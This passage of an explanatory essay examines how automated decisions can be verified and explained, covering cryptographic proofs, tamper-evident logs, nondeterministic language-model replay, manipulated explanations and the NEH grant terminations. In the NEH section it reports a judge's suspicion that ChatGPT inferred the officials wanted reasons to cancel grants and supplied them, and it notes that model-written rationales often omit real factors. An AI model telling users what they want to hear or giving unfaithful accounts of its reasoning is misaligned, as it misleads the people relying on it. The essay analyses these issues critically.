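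The published fingerprint doesn't reveal the rule. But changing even one character of the file would change the fingerprint, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. So the foundation would have to use the same rule to explain both Priya's and Tom's results.

The foundation could still refuse to hand over the file, which would show that it had misbehaved but not how. Kroll and colleagues propose using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. The decider seals the rule, the applicant's data and the outcome separately, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives the outcome. Anyone can check the proof without seeing what was sealed.

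Decisions that involve chance need an extra step, because a dishonest decision-maker could draw several sets of random numbers and keep the one it likes. For the US lottery for 50,000 immigration visas a year, Kroll and colleagues suggest generating all the random numbers from a single starting number, called a seed. The seed would be made by combining numbers from several sources, so that the government can't control it.

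### Proving where an explanation came from

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends this from decisions to explanations. A bank that keeps its model secret could use one model to decide and another to explain, or adjust the settings of the explanation tool, LIME, until it likes the result. Under this system, the bank commits to its model in advance, and the settings are either public or part of the commitment. The applicant sends a random number with her application so that the bank can't choose which altered cases LIME will examine. She then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that the committed model and the agreed procedure produced both.

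| | Standard LIME | A version that starts from the nearest case with the opposite decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to create the proof | 1.2 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10 KB | 18 KB |

These times are practical for a loan decision, but they are for tiny neural networks with two layers of 16 units each. Language models require much more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system that took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs are almost 20 times as large, and each one shows only part of the calculation.

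Long answers are especially slow to prove because a language model repeats its calculation for every token. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days with that earlier system. A one-word decision therefore takes much less time to prove than one that follows pages of visible reasoning.

### Logs that reveal tampering

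A decision-maker can also keep a log in which outsiders can detect alterations. In the simplest version, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone changes an entry from March, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Correcting the next entry changes that entry's fingerprint too, so hiding the change requires rewriting every later entry in the log.

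The decider could get around this by rewriting every later entry too. It could also delete the end of the log, or all of it. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges that its own check accepts an empty log or one that stops early. The remedy is to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an independent organisation, as *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests. The outside copy matters because, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out, it makes no sense to trust an operator to vouch for its own log when it is a party to the dispute.

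An outsider can check that an entry is in the log without reading the whole log. Software can combine the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one fingerprint represents every entry. This takes about 27 rounds for a log of 80 million entries, so a short chain of fingerprints is enough to show that the log contains a given entry. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 KB of proof for a log of that size.

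The foundation's log showed that the secretary rejected the late application at 9:10 on 3 March. If the foundation had sent out that day's fingerprint, it couldn't have inserted the entry after the applicant complained. But the secretary could still have typed a false reason into the log at 9:10.

### Why replaying a language model can fail

An investigator with a saved model and a good log can rerun the decision. *AUDITA* (2026) records each model's fingerprint and random seed for this purpose. Even so, rerunning a language model can give a different answer.

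If the bank uses a developer's model over the internet and the developer retires that version, the bank can't rerun it, and the replacement may decide differently. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations commit to versioned public models.

The input may also be incomplete. Kroll and colleagues say that a system is reproducible only if it records everything it receives from its surroundings. For the bank's model, this includes the application, the bank's standing instructions, and any documents or search results the model retrieved. If the model looked up the applicant's credit report on 3 March and the bank saved only a link to it, an investigator who used that link in June might give the model a different report.

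Even with the same model and input, tiny rounding differences can change the answer. The order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the rounded result. Suppose it keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to choose the most likely token at every step. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The main cause was that the server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests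 affects the order in which it adds numbers. An applicant's result could therefore depend on how busy the server was.

After the researchers made the order of addition independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time to handle 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Changing the hardware can also cause differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that using more precise numbers almost eliminated these differences. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers another fix, which makes the outputs of models running at different precisions more similar but doesn't guarantee that they match.

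A replay may approve an applicant whom the bank rejected even if the bank told the truth, so an investigator should rerun the case many times, say 1,000. If about half the runs approve her, the original rejection could easily have been genuine. If all 1,000 do, either the bank used something other than the saved model and input, or its records are incomplete.

### What a proof leaves open

A successful proof shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. If it covers an explanation, it also shows that the bank ran the agreed explanation method correctly, but not that the method gives faithful explanations. The bank could commit to Slack and colleagues' racist model, run LIME on it as agreed and prove that it had done so, and the explanation would still hide the role of race. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a bank from training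 a model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

The same is true of explanations that a language model writes itself. If the model writes "your debts were too high", a proof can show that nobody at the bank altered the sentence, but not that the debts affected the decision.

The bank can also choose which model to commit to. Chou and colleagues show that someone can edit a sufficiently flexible model to reverse one person's result while leaving the others unchanged. They tried this on four standard datasets, including loan applications and predictions of rearrest. They could reverse every decision they tried except one person's, and the edited models' overall performance stayed within 1% of the original's. The bank could also train many reasonable models and keep one that rejects the person it wants to reject. Each extra kind of access helps an auditor detect both methods, but picking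 from many models is harder to detect than editing one.

| What the auditor has | Edited model | Cherry-picked model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the ability to submit test cases | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a plan for choosing the model, registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

A proof of training shows that a model came from a stated training process, which can help an outsider detect edited models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token test on models with up to 13 billion parameters. But the developer still supplies the training data, and Chou and colleagues warn that the developer could design it to get the model they want. A bank that commits to its model before an applicant applies is much less likely to have chosen the model to reject her personally,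 though it could still have chosen one that is unfair to people like her.

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) adds that bias often comes from society rather than from the code. A bank could faithfully apply a rule it had sealed years earlier and still discriminate. Kroll and colleagues likewise say that consistently following a rule doesn't make it a good one.

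The same cryptography can also show whether a different input would have changed the decision, which is more useful to know. Kroll and colleagues point out that a decision-maker could prove that someone's credit score would have been the same if her gender had been different. The bank could likewise let a rejected applicant name another postcode, then prove what its committed model would have decided, without showing her the model. She should choose the postcode, because the bank could pick one it knows makes no difference.

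## Can an automated allocator explain its decisions better than a human committee?

An allocator divides a scarce good among people who want it. Whether an automated allocator can explain its decisions better than a human committee depends on the type of automation. Some automated allocators are published formulas that anyone can work through by hand, while others are language models with billions of parameters. A language model that writes out its reasons is more like a committee than a formula.

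### The applicant ranked 41st

Suppose the foundation receives 400 applications and can fund 40. Maya comes 41st and asks why she missed out.

If the foundation uses a published formula, it can tell an applicant exactly how it reached its decision. Referees mark each application out of 100 on three criteria, and the formula multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results.

| | Weight | Maya (41st) | Applicant in 40th place |
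| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | 0.5 | 80 | 78 |
| Track record | 0.3 | 70 | 72 |
| Value for money | 0.2 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | | 73.0 | 73.6 |

Maya would have won with two more marks for methods or four more for value for money. She can check her total with a calculator, and anyone who has all 400 sets of marks can check her rank. The formula explains exactly how the marks led to the decision, but not the human judgements behind them, such as why a referee gave her methods 80 rather than 82.

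The foundation could instead use a scoring model trained on past projects to predict which new ones will succeed. Suppose it gives Maya 0.612 and the applicant in 40th place 0.615. The model has no simple weights to publish, but staff can change one detail of her application at a time and rerun it. If an application has 30 details, that takes 30 reruns and perhaps a few seconds. They might find that one more publication would have raised her score to 0.619, enough to win an award.

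That finding doesn't mean publications make projects succeed. Among the past projects, publications may simply have been more common at large, well-equipped laboratories. Someone also had to define success for the training data. If success meant publishing papers within three years, the model will favour fields that publish quickly.

A language model could read each application, score it and write a paragraph of reasons. Its scores may vary between runs, so the foundation might repeat the round 100 times and find that Maya wins an award in 47 runs and the applicant who originally came 40th wins one in 53. The accurate answer to "why them rather than me?" is then mostly luck. The model's written reasons might still include a lack of detail in her methods. That may explain why she rarely makes the top 20, but not why she came 41st rather than 40th. Repeating the round takes 40,000 readings,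 which would cost £2,000 at 5p each. Rerunning only Maya's application would cost £5, but it would compare her scores with a fixed cut-off, when the cut-off would also vary if the whole round were repeated.

With a committee, Maya can ask for the score sheets and minutes, but nobody can rerun the meeting. The foundation could convene a second panel to see how much luck was involved. Nine people spending half an hour on each of the 400 applications would need 1,800 hours in total, or 90 hours if they reviewed only the 20 applications nearest the cut-off. A second panel would show whether other people would have funded her, but not why the first nine didn't.

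Maya may also reply with new information, for example that her budget wrongly included a £60,000 microscope that her university is donating. The formula and the learned model can't take this into account until a person changes a mark or a figure. A language model or a committee can read her letter and reconsider, though either might be responding to the complaint rather than to the microscope. The foundation can test the language model for this by substituting an equally long and polite letter with no new information. If her score rises just as much, the microscope wasn't the reason for the increase.

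| | Published formula | Learned scoring model | Language model | Committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaying the decision | Exact | Normally exact, with the saved model and inputs | Possible, but the result may vary | Not possible |
| Counterfactual tests | Done by hand | Cheap | Cheap, but each needs many repeats | Slow, and need fresh panels |
| Record of the decision | Complete from the marks onwards | Complete, but hard to interpret | Complete if staff save the model, inputs and outputs, but hard to interpret | Only what members wrote down |
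| Accuracy of its own account | The formula is the account | Gives none without a separate tool | Often leaves factors out | Fair for obvious factors, poor for others |
| Answering a new objection | Needs a person | Needs a person | Can respond, and staff can test the response | Can respond, but the response is hard to test |

### Recomputing a place in the queue for lungs

Since March 2023, the US transplant system has used a published formula to rank people waiting for a deceased donor's lungs by a score out of 100. The table shows the maximum points at launch, with invented scores for two patients.

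| | Maximum | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical urgency | 25 | 6 | 9 |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 | 18 | 17 |
| Biology that makes a match harder, such as blood type or height | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Being under 18, or having once donated an organ | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 36 |

If patient A asks why B is ahead of her, the answer is that B scores four points higher on urgency and transport, while A scores only three points higher on survival and biology. A's doctors can recompute her score from her records. Recomputing her rank also requires the other patients' medical data, which she has no right to see, so the transplant network or an auditor has to do it.

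The weights also affect the ranking. If urgency had been worth up to 12.5 points and survival up to 37.5, Patient A would have ranked ahead of B, with 41 points to B's 40. A committee chose the weights after surveying patients and clinicians, running simulations and inviting public comments. Those records help explain why urgency and survival both count, but it is harder to say why each is worth 25 points rather than 20 or 30. People can check an explanation of that choice only as well as they can check any other committee's reasons.

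Still, there is an advantage to having people decide once, in public, how to weigh urgency against survival, before anyone knows which patients will gain. A committee that decided this separately for each patient could shift the weights to fit the person, as people did in the hiring experiments. A fixed formula also makes faults easier to find. Soon after the launch, monitoring showed that patients with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than before, and the network adjusted the points for blood type that September.

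The score decides only who gets the first offer. The patient's transplant team can decline the lungs on her behalf, and the lungs then go to someone further down the list. The team has to choose a reason from a standard list of codes. So patient A could get an exact explanation of why she was second in line for one pair of lungs, but only a short code for why she didn't receive the next pair, for which she was first in line.

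When a hospital declines donor lungs and records a code for poor donor quality, the code may be accurate, but the hospital could have declined them for many other reasons. Another hospital's decision to accept the same lungs doesn't prove the code wrong, because surgeons differ in how much risk they will take and patients differ in how much they can bear. An investigator would have to compare the lungs a hospital declined with similar lungs it accepted. If the hospital cited donor quality far more often at weekends for lungs of the same quality, a staff shortage would be a more likely explanation.

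Peters points out that experts often learn a rule deliberately, practise it until it becomes automatic, and later forget the reasons for it. A surgeon who gives a thin explanation for a quick refusal may therefore have good reasons that she can no longer state. But Peters acknowledges that people can absorb prejudices in the same way, and a refusal code doesn't show whether the surgeon acted on trained instinct or prejudice.

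### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to describe how officials chose which grants to end.

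NEH staff had already rated recent grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the new administration opposed. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, then took over. Fox went through the grants that staff had rated as unrelated. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation, in under 120 characters, or roughly 20 words. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know what definition ChatGPT was using. Neither man read the grant applications.

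ChatGPT answered yes for all of these projects:

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation |
| --- | --- |
| A whaling museum's new pavilion | It would create an "inclusive" experience |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It would celebrate the culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digitising Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It would share "valuable cultural heritage" |
| An edition of ancient Roman laws | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
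| A history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes | It summarised the project and added "#DEI" |

Counterfactual tests could show what produced these answers. The museum's description contained the word "inclusive", so an investigator could delete that word and see whether the answer changes to no. The plastics project has no such obvious trigger, so the investigator would have to vary the question instead. ABC News' *2 DOGE staffers say 'no' regrets for people losing income* (2026) quotes a different prompt from the court filings, one that asked ChatGPT to answer from the perspective of someone looking for DEI grants. Running both prompts on the same descriptions would show how many more yeses the second prompt produces.

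McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is plausible, but the only evidence she gives is that many of the explanations were weak. To test it, an investigator could ask about each project in a new conversation, using neutral wording and the version of ChatGPT that Fox used in March 2025.

### Whose decision did the rationale explain?

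At best, ChatGPT's sentence explained why it had answered yes. It didn't explain why a museum should lose its grant over a yes, because Fox and Cavanaugh made that rule. The grantees got neither explanation. The NEH's letters said that their grants no longer fitted its needs and priorities, and that it was redirecting money to further the president's agenda.

| Decision | Who made it | Explanation at the time |
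| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the project related to DEI | NEH staff or ChatGPT | A rating, or a sentence in a spreadsheet |
| Whether to end the grant | Fox and Cavanaugh | Lists and emails that grantees didn't see |
| What to tell the grantee | DOGE staff, under the acting chairman's name | Agency priorities and the president's agenda |

The version of the letter that McMahon reproduces doesn't mention DEI, and it claims that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms. McMahon found that the officials had not determined this for individual grantees, so the reason was false for any grantee who had kept to the terms. The statement about priorities was closer to the truth, but so vague that it would have fitted any grant the officials chose to end.

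The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, hadn't made the decision that his letters announced. He didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April, he emailed Fox that funding should continue for a project if the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but acknowledged that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation.

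McDonald later testified that he had made the final decision, and ABC News reports that Cavanaugh said agency heads had the final say. McMahon didn't accept this. The email contradicted it, as did messages from two other NEH officials, who told grantees at the time that DOGE had ended their awards. Checking the email and messages is a record test, and it was much more informative than asking the people involved who had decided.

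McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the officials linked to DEI and ended for that reason alone. For many of these, though, the rationale may not pass the but-for test. The officials' lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, roughly 420 more than McMahon's count, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. If these counts are comparable, about nine in ten grants without a DEI finding were cancelled too. Cavanaugh testified that the officials couldn't keep a grant that related to DEI, so a DEI finding was enough to end a grant, but the grant would often have been cancelled without one.

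This fits other testimony. McDonald said the aim was to start with "a clean slate", and his deputy at the time, Adam Wolfson, said Fox and Cavanaugh came to target any grant that didn't suit the new administration's priorities. The museum's grant might therefore have ended even if ChatGPT had answered no. The rationale would then be one of two reasons, either of which was enough to end the grant.

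The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

Fox defended some of the answers when lawyers questioned him. For example, he agreed that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was related to DEI because it amplified "marginalized" female voices. ChatGPT's rationale had used almost the same words. His testimony can't show whether he held that view independently or took it from the spreadsheet.

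On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She found that DOGE had "blatantly used protected characteristics" such as race and sex to choose which grants to terminate, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she also held that ending the grants because the Biden administration had awarded them was unconstitutional, so the government couldn't have saved the terminations by arguing that it would have ended the grants anyway for that reason.

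The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The case is before the federal appeals court in New York, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, by the advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center. ACLS (2026), one of the groups that sued, told grantees that the government must obey the ruling in the meantime. The appeal could change the ruling on whether the terminations were lawful, but it is unlikely to affect what the emails and spreadsheets show about how officials chose the grants.

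### When a person approves the recommendation

Many organisations have a person approve what an AI system recommends. An explanation of the outcome then has to cover both the system's recommendation and the person's decision.

Suppose the language model recommends 40 of the 400 applications, and a programme officer at the foundation reviews its recommendations. She replaces two and approves 38. An approval rate of 95% could mean that she checked every application carefully and mostly agreed, or that she barely looked. We can't tell which from her written reasons, because she could have based them on the model's paragraph in either case.

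The foundation can test whether the officer's review has a real effect by running a rehearsal before it sends any letters. It replaces 20 of the 40 recommended applications with ones that the model ranked below 300th, and writes an equally confident paragraph for each. If the officer rejects 18 of the 20, her review has a real effect. If she rejects two, the model is making most of the decisions, and she is explaining its choices after the fact. The result could also affect whether the EU's rules on automated decisions apply.

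The officer could also write down her own view of some applications, picked at random, before she sees the model's recommendation. If she agrees with the model 60% of the time on those and 95% of the time on the rest, the recommendation is changing her mind in many cases. This may be for the better, since the recommendation may reflect things she missed. But an applicant who hears only the officer's reasons wouldn't know that the model had influenced her.

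The officer's review doesn't help Maya, who came 41st, because the officer read only the 40 recommended applications. A letter telling Maya that a member of staff had reviewed the results would be true, but only the model had assessed her application. To give rejected applicants a human decision, the officer would have to read some of their applications too, starting with the ones just below the cut-off.

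### Should software have to explain more than people do?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold software to a double standard. People can't fully explain their own decisions either, so it is unrealistic to demand much more of an algorithm. They think software should justify a decision as a person would, by giving the reasons for it rather than describing its technical workings.

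The evidence partly supports this. People know the weights they give to listed factors fairly well, but they miss influences such as a product's position, and language models miss similar influences. It is harder to say whether people and models explain themselves equally well, because in 2022 Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions, and the human and AI studies described here used different tasks.

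The humanities case shows the value and limits of explanations in ordinary language. McDonald could read ChatGPT's rationales and see that some made no sense, which he couldn't have done with a list of the model's parameters. But a sensible rationale would have satisfied him whether or not it was the real basis for the answer. Checking whether it was requires rerunning the model. Nobody can rerun a committee, so if software's explanations only had to be as good as people's, its owners could refuse to allow reruns.

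There are other reasons to ask more of software than of a human panel. Some faults appear only in the technical details. For example, if an applicant's result depends on how busy the server was, an explanation that gives reasons for the decision will not include this. A panel member's right to privacy also limits how far an investigator may probe their thinking. Software has no such right, although its owner may have trade secrets and the applicants in its data have a right to privacy.

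Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies to Zerilli and colleagues that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, the hidden part of their decision-making may be more dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and work much like one another, so we have a good idea of what they will and won't do. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different goals. Hill expects people to continue to be racist in predictable ways, but fears that AI will develop new forms of racism and new ways to hide them.

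Human bias is less predictable than Hill's argument suggests, since forecasts about the police chief experiment failed. The AI systems tested so far are also more alike than it implies. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the systems' unmentioned gender and race biases all ran in the same direction.

Hill's point about the speed of change is stronger. A bank can replace its model overnight, and last year's tests may reveal little about the new one. Similarity between models also has a drawback. If most funders used the same model, an applicant it undervalued would lose out with all of them, whereas different panels might at least make different mistakes.

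People tend to act on the reasons they have given, which counts in favour of human explanations. As evidence, Peters cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, in which participants who had explained why they chose a face they had not actually chosen went on to choose that face later. In a similar study, people came to hold a political opinion that the researchers had falsely attributed to them. The change often lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the opinion.

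But the same experiments show that people can commit themselves to a mistaken explanation. If the panel was wrong about why it rejected Maya, it may now mark down other applicants for a fault that never mattered before. Peters also argues that because others rarely accuse people of inconsistency, people must usually live up to their stated reasons. The lack of accusations is weak evidence about a grant panel, since applicants hardly ever see each other's letters and would have little chance to notice an inconsistency.

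Software may eventually gain this kind of self-regulation. A foundation could have a language model read its own earlier letters before each new decision. The foundation could then change a reason in one of those letters and see whether later decisions changed to match.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes the strongest case for automation, arguing that software can make discrimination easier to detect. Investigators can examine the data and goals that its developers chose, and can ask what it would have decided if an applicant had been different. The paper argues that this depends on rules requiring organisations to keep the necessary records and open them to scrutiny.

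The two sets of cancelled US grants support this. At the Energy Department, grantees had to rely on the pattern of cancellations and the government's eventual admission as evidence. At the NEH, Fox left his prompt, ChatGPT's answers and a list of search terms. The list included "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and the Constitutional Accountability Center notes that the officials ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual". Someone with the same preferences who sorted the grants by hand might have left no such list.

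But the grantees got this evidence through a court order, not just because Fox had used software. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. It produced about 3,700 more, including the ones that revealed the use of ChatGPT, only after McMahon ordered it to search further. If Fox had deleted his spreadsheets, the grantees would have had much less evidence.
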